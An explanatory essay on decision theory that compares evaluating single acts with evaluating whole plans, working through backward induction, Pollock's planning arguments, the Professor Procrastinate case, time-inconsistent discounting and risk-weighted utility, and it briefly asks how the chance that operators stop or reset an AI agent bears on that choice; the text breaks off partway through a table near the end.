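# Plans versus acts in decision theory, and the commitments of AI agents that may be stopped

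## Acts, plans and what it means to evaluate each

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but possibly a company or a computer program. The textbook problem is a single choice at a single moment, such as whether to take an umbrella. But many choices depend on what the agent plans to do later. Someone who enrols in a four-year degree does so mainly because of what they mean to do after enrolling, and enrolling may be worth nothing on its own. The same holds for an AI agent, a program built on a language model that works through a long task in many steps.

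Decision theorists disagree about what such an agent should evaluate when it decides whether to take the first step. In *Are Plans Necessary?*, McDermott (2008) describes the classical view that the options are the actions the agent could perform now, and that it should perform the one that scores best by its present beliefs and desires. In this act-based evaluation, the agent predicts its own later acts much as it would predict the weather. McDermott also considers an alternative in which the options are plans, which extend into the future. In this plan-based evaluation, the agent ranks whole courses of action and performs the present act because it is part of the best one.

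### Credence, utility and expected utility

Both methods use two kinds of number. The first, a credence, measures how strongly an agent believes a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When the agent learns something, the standard rule is to condition on it, which means discarding the possibilities that the new information rules out and scaling up the credences in the rest until they sum to 1. After learning E, the agent's credence in H is P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

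A utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Utilities can't be observed directly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to illustrate how they are usually assigned. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If the person finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the person's preferences fix the relative size of the gaps, so 1, 4 and 5 would do as well as 0, 3/4 and 1.

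The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to it:

EU(act) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the slogan of the classical theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

### A job that needs preparation

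Suppose an agent can either take a sure 3 units of utility or lose 2 units to prepare a job. After preparing, it learns whether conditions are good. Its credence that they will be good is 0.8. It can then finish the job or drop it. Finishing yields 7 in good conditions and −2 in bad ones, and dropping it yields 0. The figures for finishing are net of the utility lost in finishing, but not of the 2 lost in preparing.

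A decision tree is a drawing of such a problem, with the earliest choice on the left. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses squares for choices and circles for chance events, with a payoff at the end of every path. The tree for the job starts with a square that has two branches. The first, "take 3", ends at once. The second, "prepare", leads to a circle with branches for good conditions (0.8) and bad conditions (0.2). Each of these leads to another square, where the agent either finishes or drops the job.

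An act is a single branch at the square where the agent now stands, so the agent has two acts available. A conditional plan includes an instruction for each thing the agent may learn on the way, for instance "prepare, then finish only if conditions are good". A policy is a conditional plan with an instruction for every situation the agent could face, including situations that the policy itself would keep the agent out of. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, defines a decision strategy this way, as a list with one move for every decision node in the tree. Three squares with two branches each make eight policies. Four of them begin with taking the 3 and differ only in what the agent would do about a job it never prepared. Those four amount to the same course of action, so there are five distinct courses of action in total.

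A partial plan settles some later steps and leaves others open. An example is "prepare, and decide whether to finish once the conditions are clear". Most plans people make are partial. An agent cannot assign a partial plan a definite expected utility until it fills in the open steps or predicts how it will fill them.

Plan-based evaluation goes through the whole list:

| Plan | Calculation | Expected utility |
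|---|---|---|
| Prepare, finish only if conditions are good | −2 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 | 3.6 |
| Prepare, finish in any conditions | −2 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−2) | 3.2 |
| Take the sure payoff | 3 | 3 |
| Prepare, then drop the job in any conditions | −2 + 0 | −2 |
| Prepare, finish only if conditions are bad | −2 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) | −2.4 |

The best plan is worth 3.6 and starts with preparing, so the agent prepares. Preparing is worth −2 by itself, and on this view only the plan it belongs to justifies it.

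Act-based evaluation needs a value for preparing, but the table shows that this value ranges from −2.4 to 3.6, depending on what the agent does next. Backward induction determines the value by solving the tree from its last choices to its first. In good conditions, finishing brings 7 and dropping the job brings 0, so the agent would finish, and that square is worth 7. In bad conditions, finishing brings −2 and dropping the job brings 0, so the agent would drop it, and that square is worth 0. The circle is therefore worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6. Subtracting the 2 for preparation makes preparing worth 3.6, which is more than the sure payoff of 3, so the agent prepares. If it later chooses as it predicted, it will do exactly what the best plan on the list prescribes.

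The later comparisons leave out the 2 that the agent has already spent. Subtracting it from both options would give 5 against −2 in good conditions and −4 against −2 in bad ones, so the better option in each case would be the same.

### Why both methods reach the same choice

Write g for what the agent does in good conditions and b for what it does in bad ones. Every plan that begins with preparing then has the value

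−2 + 0.8 × V(g) + 0.2 × V(b)

where V(g) and V(b) are the payoffs from that point on. The choice of g affects only the middle term and the choice of b only the last. Since the credences are never negative, improving one term can never lower the total, and the way to make the sum as large as possible is to make each term as large as possible separately. Backward induction does just that. In a longer tree the argument repeats: replace each of the last squares with the value of its best branch, which gives a shorter tree, and carry on until only the first square remains. A finite tree guarantees that the process has somewhere to start and that it ends.

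In the job example the agent learns everything that matters before it makes its last choice. Usually it learns less, and then the argument also depends on how the agent updates. Huntley and Troffaes describe a walker in the Lake District who may buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to carry a waterproof. After subtracting one unit of utility for the price of the newspaper, carrying the waterproof is worth 9 in rain and 14 in dry weather, and leaving it behind is worth 4 in rain and 19 in dry weather. Huntley and Troffaes give no probabilities, but we can add them. Suppose that at breakfast the walker plans what to do if the paper forecasts rain. Carrying the waterproof gains 5 if it then rains and loses 5 if it stays dry, so the plan should include the waterproof if P(forecast of rain, and rain) is greater than P(forecast of rain, and dry). After reading a forecast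 of rain, the walker should carry the waterproof if P(rain | forecast of rain) is greater than one half. These tests are equivalent because conditioning divides both of the breakfast probabilities by P(forecast of rain). A walker who updated in some other way could plan one choice at breakfast and then make a different one after reading the forecast.

A decision problem is in normal form when the agent chooses from a list of complete plans, and in extensive form when it chooses at each square as it gets there. Huntley and Troffaes note that the two forms are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected utility, but may not be for other agents. They link this equivalence to subtree perfectness, the property that what an agent should do from some point onwards does not depend on the larger problem that led there. In their example, a person plans to pass up scones and then choose ice cream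 over cake. The plan has this property if the person would also choose ice cream when cake and ice cream were the only things ever on offer.

The agreement makes backward induction a great convenience. A tree with ten two-way squares has 1,024 policies, while backward induction needs only ten comparisons.

It also means that an agent can rank plans without committing to any of them. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a forum essay from 2026, notes that describing the candidates as plans is only a matter of notation and does not imply that the agent has bound itself in advance. Hammond goes further, observing that a plan determines only the agent's first move, since the agent is free to revise the rest when it reaches a later square. An agent that prepares the job because of the 3.6 in the table can therefore recalculate once it knows the conditions, and it will get the same answer.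 The question of whether the agent should give the earlier plan any weight in itself arises only where recalculating would give a different answer.

### The conditions for agreement

The argument relies on six assumptions about the agent and its situation.

- The agent has stable expected-utility preferences: it ranks its options by expected utility at every square, and with the same utilities each time.
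- It updates by conditioning, so that its credences at a later square are the ones it already held on the supposition that it would learn what it has now learned.
- It has perfect memory, and so still knows at each square what it has done and found out.
- Outcomes depend on its acts, and not on its having adopted a plan or on anyone's having predicted it; nobody pays the agent for merely intending to finish the job.
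- Deliberation is free, so that working out the best branch again at every square takes no time or effort away from anything else.
- The agent is confident that it will choose well later, since the value of 7 for the square in good conditions presupposes that it will in fact finish (what it should do when it doubts this is one of the main points of dispute between the two approaches).

A strong result by Hammond supports the requirement of expected-utility preferences. He considers every finite decision tree and asks what preferences an agent must have if its behaviour in all of them can be explained as avoiding consequences that it could have foreseen it would regret. His theorem gives three conditions, which are jointly necessary and sufficient. The preferences must be complete and transitive, so that the agent can compare any two prospects and its rankings never form a cycle. They must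 satisfy the independence axiom, so that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. And they must satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle, so that if two options have the same result when some event happens, the choice between them depends only on their results when it does not. The last two conditions closely resemble the step in the proof above where each term of the sum could be maximised separately. The three conditions do not quite imply expected utility, for which Hammond needs further assumptions, including one about continuity.

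Some people who reject the independence axiom deny that rationality requires so much. They reply that a sensible agent may follow through on its original plan instead of choosing afresh at each decision point. The theorem does show that acts and plans can disagree even when an agent's preferences look reasonable.

Statistics provides a practical case. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study rules that a researcher or regulator picks before seeing any data, such as a rule for approving drugs based on trial results. They call a way of choosing rules dynamically consistent if the rule that was best beforehand is still best after the data are in. Bayesians, who start from credences and condition on the data, are known to be dynamically consistent in any decision problem. Many statisticians prefer not to use prior credences and instead choose the rule with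 the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from what someone who knew the truth could have achieved. Lim and Park find that in many realistic settings, someone who chose a rule this way may want to abandon it after seeing the data. The rule matches what a Bayesian with one particular set of prior credences would do, but those credences are derived from the worst-case calculation, and the person who chose the rule need not hold them.

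The condition that outcomes depend only on acts is easy to overlook because theorists often build it into the set-up. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* describes consequentialism, in the decision theorist's sense, as judging an act solely by its possible consequences. Huntley and Troffaes likewise assume that the agent's decision makes no difference to how it should assess the possible states of the world, and they set aside cases where it does. The assumption is harmless for the walker, since waterproofs do not affect the weather. It is much less safe when other people try to predict what an agent will do and treat the agent accordingly.

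Treating deliberation as if it took no time or effort is an idealisation for any real agent. Hammond acknowledges that even a rational decision maker has to work with a bounded decision tree, which leaves some possibilities out, and that the agent may face consequences it could not have predicted from that tree. This is one reason people make partial plans and fill them in as they go.

The risk of interruption is not among the six conditions. The operator of an AI agent may stop, reset or replace it before it finishes a task, so the agent may prepare for a job and never get to do it. This risk seems to be one more chance event. The tree for the job could include another circle between preparing and finishing, and both methods would take it into account in the same way, although the best choice might change. But interruptions tend to bring other changes. A reset may erase the agent's memory,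 a replacement may have different aims, and people who know that the agent may be gone tomorrow have less reason to rely on what it undertakes today. Does the risk of being stopped by itself affect the choice between evaluating acts and evaluating plans, or does it matter only when one of the six conditions also fails?

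## Whether the thing to choose is an act or a plan

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock denies that ranking acts is equivalent to ranking plans. He holds that an agent should choose a plan, and that classical decision theory, under which an agent chooses acts one at a time, is a bad guide even to running errands. He was addressing designers of planning software, who applied the theory's rule of maximising expected utility to plans and assumed that the theory allowed this. If a good plan can include an act that the agent would not choose on its own merits, ranking plans conflicts with the classical theory, and anyone who wants to rank plans must first show that the theory is wrong.

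### Acts that interfere and acts that combine

Pollock's argument has four steps:

1. Classical decision theory evaluates each act by its own expected utility and tells the agent to perform the best one.
2. Acts interact. Performing one can change the probabilities and utilities that determine how good another would be.
3. Acts that are best singly therefore need not be best together.
4. So the agent should evaluate the whole group of acts. A group of acts that the agent considers as a unit is a plan, and a single act is rational only because a well-chosen plan contains it.

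A delivery robot with a low battery illustrates how acts interfere. It has to decide where to recharge and whether to do so before or after delivering a package. Until it picks a station, recharging first looks better. But the cheapest station is far from the package's destination, in a part of town where the robot has enough other business to fill the afternoon. If it goes there, it may do better to deliver the package first. Or it can recharge first at a different, more expensive station. The best order and the best station depend on each other, so the robot cannot choose them separately and then combine the choices.

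In the other example, acts achieve something together. An agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads fit, but carrying them together may damage the springs, and there is time for two trips. Pollock gives no figures, but the following fit his description. Delivering each metal adds 10 to utility, each trip subtracts 1, and a double load has a 0.3 chance of causing damage that subtracts 20, which lowers its expected utility by 6.

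| Course of action | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the gold only | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| Carry the silver only | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| Carry both on one trip | 20 − 1 − 6 | 13 |
| Carry the gold on one trip and the silver on another | 9 + 9 | 18 |

The double load scores best of the three single trips, so an agent that compared only those would overload the truck. Making two trips is better still, though neither trip alone beats the double load. Pollock concludes that the agent should carry the gold without the other load because doing so is part of the two-trip plan.

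### What the first trip is worth

A defender of act-based evaluation can accept every figure in the table and still reject the conclusion. Carrying the gold is worth 9 only if the silver then stays where it is. An agent loading the truck will normally expect to come back for the silver, and act-based evaluation takes that prediction into account. Let q be the agent's credence that it will fetch the silver if it takes the gold first. Then

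EU(gold first) = 9 + 9q

This is more than 13 whenever q is greater than 4/9. Once the gold is delivered, fetching the silver brings 9 and leaving it brings 0, so an agent that chooses well will fetch it. If the agent knows this about itself, its q is close to 1, and it values the first trip at nearly 18. The robot can likewise predict where it would recharge if it delivered the package first and where it would recharge if it didn't, and compare the two afternoons.

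Pollock anticipates part of this reply. He allows that his examples might show only that acts have no definite expected utility in isolation, but says that the classical theory then has nothing to work with. If acts do have one, he argues, choosing by it leads to the wrong group of acts. This leaves out the possibility that an act has a definite expected utility once the agent has credences about what it will do next. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock 2003), a longer version of the paper, comes closer to addressing this possibility. Pollock observes there that an act's expected utility would ordinarily reflect the chance that the agent also performs some of the alternatives. He objects that this "is not what we want", and stipulates that evaluating an act means evaluating it without any of its alternatives.

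If the silver trip counts as one of the alternatives, this stipulation makes 9 the right figure for the gold. The stipulation is reasonable for acts the agent must choose between at a single moment, such as turning left and turning right. It is much harder to justify for a trip the agent could make an hour later. When the agent stands beside the truck, its alternatives are the ways it could load the truck now, and a later trip with the silver would probably follow loading the gold. So the argument succeeds against an agent that ignores its own future acts, but not against the act-based agent described in the previous section, which takes them into account.

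The agent may still need to think about plans, because to judge how likely it is to make the second trip, it may have to work out that the trip is worth making. Morton, in a review of Pollock's book *Thinking about Acting* (2006), reconstructs the case for plans as follows. The value of doing A usually differs a great deal from the value of doing A and B, so anyone who evaluates A has to settle which further acts come with it, and large packages of acts have the most stable values. An act-based agent settles this by predicting the further acts, and a plan-based agent by choosing them. Whether plans are necessary, the question in the title of McDermott's paper, then depends on whether an agent can predict its further acts instead of choosing them.

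### An agent that doubts it will follow through

The two come apart when an agent doubts that it will later do what it should. In the earlier example of the job that needs preparation, let f be the agent's credence that it will finish if conditions are good. Then

EU(prepare) = −2 + 0.8 × 7 × f = −2 + 5.6f

Preparing is worth 3.6 when f is 1, as before, but only 0.8 when f is 0.5, in which case the agent takes the sure 3 instead. Preparing is better only if f is above roughly 0.89. The plan "prepare, then finish only if conditions are good" is worth 3.6 whatever f is, because its value is calculated assuming the agent carries it out.

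If the agent is right that it finishes only half the time, trusting the table of plans will get it an average of 0.8 on such jobs, when it could have had 3. If its doubt is mistaken, it loses 0.6 each time it takes the 3. It may never discover the mistake, because it never reaches the point where it could see itself finish. Defenders of resolute choice would say that the agent can simply stick to the plan, which helps only if the agent has grounds for believing that it will.

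Philosophers have argued about this choice for decades, usually using a case that Jackson and Pargetter published in 1986. In the version given by Hedden (2012) in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Professor Procrastinate has been asked to write an article for a prestigious volume. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write it. The worst would be for him to accept and not write it, which would frustrate the editors and lose him future invitations. Declining is in between. He is able to write the article, but he believes that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it.

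According to actualism, the merit of an act depends on what the agent would actually do afterwards, so the professor should decline, because he would not write the article after accepting. According to possibilism, it depends on the best that the agent could do afterwards, so he should accept, because his best course starts with accepting. Act-based evaluation is close to actualism, but uses the agent's credences instead of the facts. If the three outcomes are worth 10 (accept and write), 5 (decline) and 0 (accept and not write), the professor should accept only if his credence that he will write is above one half. Plan-based evaluation gives the same answer as possibilism as long as accepting and writing is on the list of plans.

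Possibilists can complain that actualism excuses the professor because of his own fault. On that view, a diligent colleague with the same invitation ought to accept, but the professor is allowed to decline because he is lazy. Actualists can reply that it is bad advice to tell him to accept when he knows that accepting will lead to the worst outcome. Both complaints seem fair, but the possibilist's is about how to judge the professor's conduct over the whole episode, while the actualist's is about what he should write back to the editors today, which is the question decision theory is supposed to answer.

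Hedden shows the problem with accepting both verdicts. If the professor ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, then he both ought to accept and ought not to, because in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, an obligation to do two things entails an obligation to do each. Chisholm, who discussed this sort of case in 1963, concluded that we must reject the logic. Jackson and Pargetter thought that the professor could meet all his obligations. They were asking what he ought to do given how he will in fact behave, and if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he ought to have declined. Their answer does not help with Hedden's question, which is what the professor ought to do given his beliefs, because writing the article later would not change what he believed when the invitation arrived.

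Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be a rational choice in a hypothetical problem where the options are whole plans. He calls it rationally implementable if, at each choice point, the agent could rationally choose what the plan prescribes there. The professor's plan to accept and write is choosable, since it leads to the best outcome, and writing is rational once the professor has accepted. But by the act-based standard the plan is not implementable, because someone who expects to procrastinate cannot rationally take the first step of accepting.

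### What counts as an option

Hedden blames the professor's conflicting obligations on the assumption that an agent's options include everything it is able to do. He is interested in the sense of "ought" that depends on the agent's beliefs. In this sense, someone with good reason to think that some pills are painkillers ought to give them to a friend with a headache, even if the pills are really rat poison. He argues that for this "ought" to guide an agent, the agent must be able to do each of its options and must believe that it can, and agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

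Ordinary acts do not always meet these requirements. Suppose a hiker comes to a swollen creek. If she can ford it but seriously doubts that, it would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. If she wrongly believes that she can ford it, it cannot be true that she ought to. Restricting her options to what she knows she can do gets both cases right, but then a hiker with the same beliefs and desires who was mistaken about her strength would have different options. Hedden's solution is that an agent's options are all and only the decisions it can make at that moment. He argues that whether someone can decide to ford the creek depends on their own state of mind, and this satisfies all three requirements.

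The view also counts the bad effects of deciding itself. Hedden gives the example of a believer who would like to stay at home on Sunday but thinks that God punishes people for deciding to skip church, though not for oversleeping. Staying at home might look good on average, because the cause might be a faulty alarm clock. But deciding to stay at home looks bad, and that seems the right thing to evaluate, since the believer is making a decision.

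If only present decisions are options, a sequence of acts is never an option. The professor may be able to decide today to accept and write, but this is a single present decision, and its value depends on what he thinks would follow from it. (On Michael Bratman's theory of intention, he could not even make the decision if he believed it would be ineffective.) Hedden concludes that requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a moment and never to an agent over time. He compares the agent's earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both cooperate rather than both defect. If both defect, it does not follow that the pair is irrational.

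Hedden assumes in this argument that the agent cannot bind itself, or does not know that it can. If it can, binding itself is another present act with its own expected utility. For the agent with f at 0.5, a device that made it certain to finish in good conditions would raise the value of its best course from 3 to 3.6, so the device would be worth 0.6 to the agent.

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, also concludes that an agent's options are decisions, by distinguishing two senses in which the professor can accept and write. In the synchronic sense, an agent can do a thing if something it can do right now would ensure that it does that thing. In the diachronic sense, an agent can do a thing if it would do it when suitably motivated both now and later. The professor has only the diachronic ability, because nothing he does today will ensure that he writes.

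Mullen uses the case of Professor Uncertain to argue that diachronic ability is the wrong test. She would procrastinate too, but she also thinks she might die before it is time to write. Suppose that an agent's options are the acts it is certain it can diachronically perform. Accepting and writing is then Professor Procrastinate's best option, so he should accept. Professor Uncertain is not certain that she will live long enough to write, so her only options are to accept and to decline. Accepting will probably annoy the editors, so she should decline. Her procrastination therefore counts against accepting, while his does not, only because she has a small chance of dying first. Mullen finds this asymmetry unacceptable and concludes that predicted irrationality should always count.

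But a defender of plans can easily reply that Professor Uncertain can be certain that she is able, in the diachronic sense, to accept and then write if she is still alive. If the list includes this conditional plan, and the chance of death is small, she should accept as well, and the asymmetry disappears. Mullen's case therefore shows that plans have to allow for interruption, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should count its own predicted failings. The same distinction applies to the prepared job. If the agent's credence of 0.5 reflects a chance that someone will stop it before it finishes, then the plan is worth only 0.8, and the agent should take the 3 on both methods. The methods disagree only if the agent would be free to finish but might not.

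How much of an agent's future we should treat as fixed also depends on what the agent controls. Portmore argues in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control* that when we ask whether an agent ought to perform an act, we should not hold fixed the beliefs, desires and intentions she will form in response to reasons, because agents have as much control over these attitudes, in the relevant sense, as over their voluntary acts. If the professor would write as soon as he formed the right intention, and forming it is under his control, then we should not hold his procrastination fixed. The case is usually told in a way that rules this out. In Mullen's version, nothing the professor does now will prevent him from procrastinating later, not even promising himself to write. A real person in his position would seldom have grounds for being so sure that he would procrastinate whatever he did.

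Philosophers disagree about what options are. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, rejects the view that they are decisions. Schwarz (2020) finds all the existing proposals unsatisfactory. He thinks that a description of an option should include only information the agent is sure of, but should still be detailed enough to distinguish each available act from the others, and that these demands often conflict. Even so, both sides can agree on what a doubting agent should do in a simple case like the prepared job, once they agree on whether its doubt should count. If the purpose is to decide what to do now, it is hard to see why a well-founded doubt should be ignored.

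### Why there may be no best plan

Pollock argues that an agent should choose between plans, but should not simply choose the plan with the highest expected utility. A plan needs to beat only the plans that compete with it, so he must first say which plans compete. Two plans obviously compete if carrying out one makes the other impossible, but they can also compete when an agent could carry out both. For example, an office robot that has to copy a document and take it to either of two offices could visit both, but it should not adopt both plans because only one delivery is needed. Pollock proposes that two plans compete if merging them produces a plan with a lower expected utility than at least one of them.

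Two plans can each compete with a third without competing with each other. A bride might want to wear exactly one borrowed item and exactly one blue item. A borrowed brooch competes with a borrowed blue scarf, and the scarf competes with a blue ribbon, but she can wear the brooch and the ribbon together. So there may be no list of alternatives from which to pick exactly one. The natural rule is instead to adopt a plan if no competing plan has a higher expected utility.

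Such a competitor nearly always exists. Suppose that delivering the document is worth 12, and that the trip to the first office subtracts 2 from this and the trip to the second subtracts 4. Going to the first office is then worth 10, and going to the second is worth 8. Suppose also that recharging the battery, an unrelated errand, is worth 5. Going to the second office and then recharging is worth 13, which is more than 10. This plan still competes with going to the first office, because making both trips and recharging is worth only 11. So the robot should not adopt the plan of going to the first office. It should not go to the second office and recharge either, because going to the first office and recharging is worth 15. A plan that includes some further errand would beat that in turn, so by this rule the robot may never adopt any plan.

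Pollock points out that a rule against plans that combine unrelated goals would also rule out the two-trip plan for the gold and the silver, which consists of two separate plans for separate goals. Anyone persuaded by that example has to allow such combinations.

Act-based evaluation handles the office robot without difficulty. If the robot expects to recharge no matter which office it visits, going to the first office is worth 15 and going to the second is worth 13. The comparison of plans went wrong because only one of them included recharging.

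### Plans for every situation

One way to stop the additions is to consider only plans that already cover everything. What Pollock calls a universal plan prescribes what the agent should do for the rest of its existence, whatever happens. Nobody can add an errand to it, and any two universal plans exclude each other. In a small decision tree like the one for the prepared job, a universal plan is what the previous section called a policy.

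Pollock objects that no real agent could find the best universal plan. An agent that took account of just 300 features of its situation, each either present or absent, would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. By comparison, he cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

He gives a puzzle to show how quickly the numbers become unmanageable. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs 2 dollars and sends a robot arm to try to remove that block. Each block removed earns 100 dollars. Half of the blocks are likely to be greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but has only a 0.1 chance of removing a greasy one. The player has 300 chances to push a button, and between them may pay a dollar to see which blocks remain.

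People quickly find the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. A first push succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and brings 53 dollars on average after costs. A second push at a block that did not move brings only 8 dollars on average, because that block must be greasy. The player has just enough pushes to push every button once. Yet Pollock counts more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge that a player could reach. None of the planning programs he surveyed at the time could solve the puzzle, and most could not represent it. He suggests that people can solve it because they need to consider only the situations that their chosen plan might lead to.

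Researchers who work with Markov decision processes might object that they compute best policies all the time. A Markov decision process models a problem by listing the possible states, the acts available in each, the probability that an act leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Solving it produces a policy with an act for every state, so a best policy exists and no extra step can improve on it.

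Pollock replies that if the states describe the whole world, the problem is far too large to solve, and if they describe a small part of it, the policy is best only for that part. Once the designer adds more acts and sources of value, the best policy for the larger problem may not contain the best policy for the smaller one. He accepts that this does no harm where a designer can keep the surroundings simple. A mail-delivery robot might do well with an optimal policy, but he doubts that a rover exploring an unknown planet could.

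The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the figure of 10⁹⁰ makes it seem. Nobody could write down a separate instruction for that many situations, but a short rule can cover a vast number of them. For example, the rule "Push the next button you have not tried" solves Pollock's own puzzle. A policy learned by a neural network is comparable, since the network computes an act from whatever input it receives instead of looking it up in a list. Pollock considers compact rules, but finds it preposterous to suppose they would let a real agent plan for every state of the world it might meet.

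The second half still applies to learned policies. Training adjusts a policy to the tasks and rewards its designers supply, and even a policy that was optimal for those might be poor for a wider problem. An agent can therefore have a policy that covers every situation without having the best policy. Such coverage answers the charge that complete policies are impossible, but it does not justify the rule that an agent should adopt only the best plan.

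### Improving a master plan

Since an agent can't search all plans, Pollock proposes that it should keep improving the ones it has. Its master plan combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The master plan is large but manageable, since thirty plans of ten steps each add up to 300 instructions, whereas a universal plan based on 300 independent conditions would need 2³⁰⁰ instructions. Much like the partial plans in Bratman's account of intention, the master plan gives no instructions for situations that none of its parts cover.

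A new plan matters only for the difference it makes to the master plan. If M is the master plan and C is a change to it, the value of the change is

MEV(C, M) = EV(M after change C) − EV(M)

where MEV stands for marginal expected value. It is rational to make the change if this is positive. Pollock calls the method locally global planning, because the agent thinks about small plans one at a time and judges each by its effect on the whole. If the office robot already intends to recharge, adding a trip to the first office raises the value of its master plan by 10, and adding a trip to the second raises it by 8. Recharging no longer distorts the comparison, since it is in the master plan either way.

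A change can remove plans as well as add them. A truck that finds a cheaper filling station should replace its old plan for buying fuel, since it can fill its tank only once. In the gold and silver example, several plans have to change together. Suppose the agent has already adopted the double load, worth 13. Adding a separate trip for the gold would lose 1, and replacing the double load with the gold trip alone would lose 4. Replacing it with both single trips would gain 5. That change satisfies the rule, but an agent that considered only one alteration at a time would never find it. Pollock acknowledges that a full theory would have to explain how an agent selects the changes it considers.

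The process has no natural end. A rover may discover that sand of a certain colour is too loose to drive on, or see a storm coming and need shelter, and it cannot redo all its earlier planning each time. It also has to act before it has thought of every possibility. Pollock therefore treats any adopted plan as provisional. Under Herbert Simon's proposal, satisficing, an agent should set a threshold and can stop once it finds a plan that reaches it, whereas Pollock's agent should still switch if it comes across a better one.

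The method's success in practice depends on four assumptions, which Pollock offers tentatively. Rough plans aimed at a single goal must usually be worth something, and the value of two merged plans must usually be the sum of their separate values. The agent must be able to detect the exceptions with a reasonable amount of computation, and small repairs must often be enough to deal with them. Pollock expects unrelated plans to be independent unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, but he leaves open whether a program could find the exceptions efficiently. Exceptions can arise in very ordinary circumstances, as in the example of the robot and its battery.

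Morton questions whether this is a good way for a limited agent to spend its effort. Someone choosing a paperback at an airport seems to have to fit each book into a plan and then compare the plans against an outline of a large part of their life. Pollock argues that the burden is manageable, but Morton replies that calculating carefully about small plans while being looser about the overall direction is only one possible compromise. Pollock does not show that other compromises would do worse. Morton adds that people make mistakes when they follow complicated procedures, so a method that saves computation may still give worse results if it is harder to follow accurately.

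Marginal expected value resembles the act-based reply to the truck example in that both evaluate one part of a course of action on the assumption that certain other acts will accompany it. Pollock assumes the acts that the agent has adopted in its master plan, while the act-based theorist assumes the acts that the agent predicts it will perform. If an agent reliably carries out what it has adopted, its master plan is also a good prediction, and the two methods will usually agree. Professor Procrastinate does not reliably carry out what he adopts. Pollock's calculation accounts for the chance that an agent will be unable to attempt a later step, but it does not separately account for the chance that the agent will be able to and won't. On a straightforward reading, adding "accept and write" would improve the professor's master plan, so he should accept the invitation despite what he knows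 about himself.

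## Plans that call for a later act the agent will not then prefer

Professor Procrastinate fails to do what he himself thinks best. An agent without this failing can still abandon a good plan, because it may prefer something else by the time it reaches a later step. The proof that ranking acts and ranking plans lead to the same choice assumes that the agent has stable preferences and maximizes expected utility. If the agent's utilities change, or if it does not weigh risks by expected utility, the plan that is best at the start can include a step that the agent will rank below an alternative when it gets there.

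### Rewards that grow as they approach

Most people would rather have a reward sooner than later. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that this preference can lead them to abandon their plans unless each further unit of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

Suppose an agent values a reward of size u that is d days away at u / (1 + d). It can have either 6 on a certain day or 10 the day after. Ten days before the smaller reward, it values that reward at 6/11, or about 0.55, and the larger one at 10/12, or about 0.83, so its best plan is to wait for the larger. When the day of the smaller reward comes, the agent values it at 6 and the larger one, still a day away, at 10/2 = 5, so it now prefers the smaller. Its ranking changes half a day before the smaller reward is due, although it has learned nothing and has applied the same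 formula throughout.

If each day of delay instead multiplied the value of a reward by a fixed factor k, the agent would compare 6 with 10k at every distance, because the remaining days would shrink both values equally. Its ranking would never change. (This leaves aside discounting that reflects a risk of being stopped.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often discount the future in the way that produces preference reversals. It describes someone who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever they get a chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence first.

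### A cautious attitude to risk

Preferences can also conflict with a plan when nothing about the agent changes. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory in which an outcome's contribution to the value of an act depends on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes, as well as on its utility and probability, so that an agent may give more weight to the worse ones. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

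REU = u₁ + r(P(u₂ or better)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂)

The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome, since it is sure to get at least that, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), a weight that depends on the probability p of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p², so it values a coin toss between 0 and 100 at 25 instead of 50.

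Suppose that this agent has a 0.89 chance of receiving 1 outright. Otherwise it must choose between a sure 1 and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 2 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A plan to take the sure 1 guarantees 1. A plan to gamble gives a 0.01 chance of 0, a 0.89 chance of 1 and a 0.10 chance of 2.

| When the agent compares them | Sure 1 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
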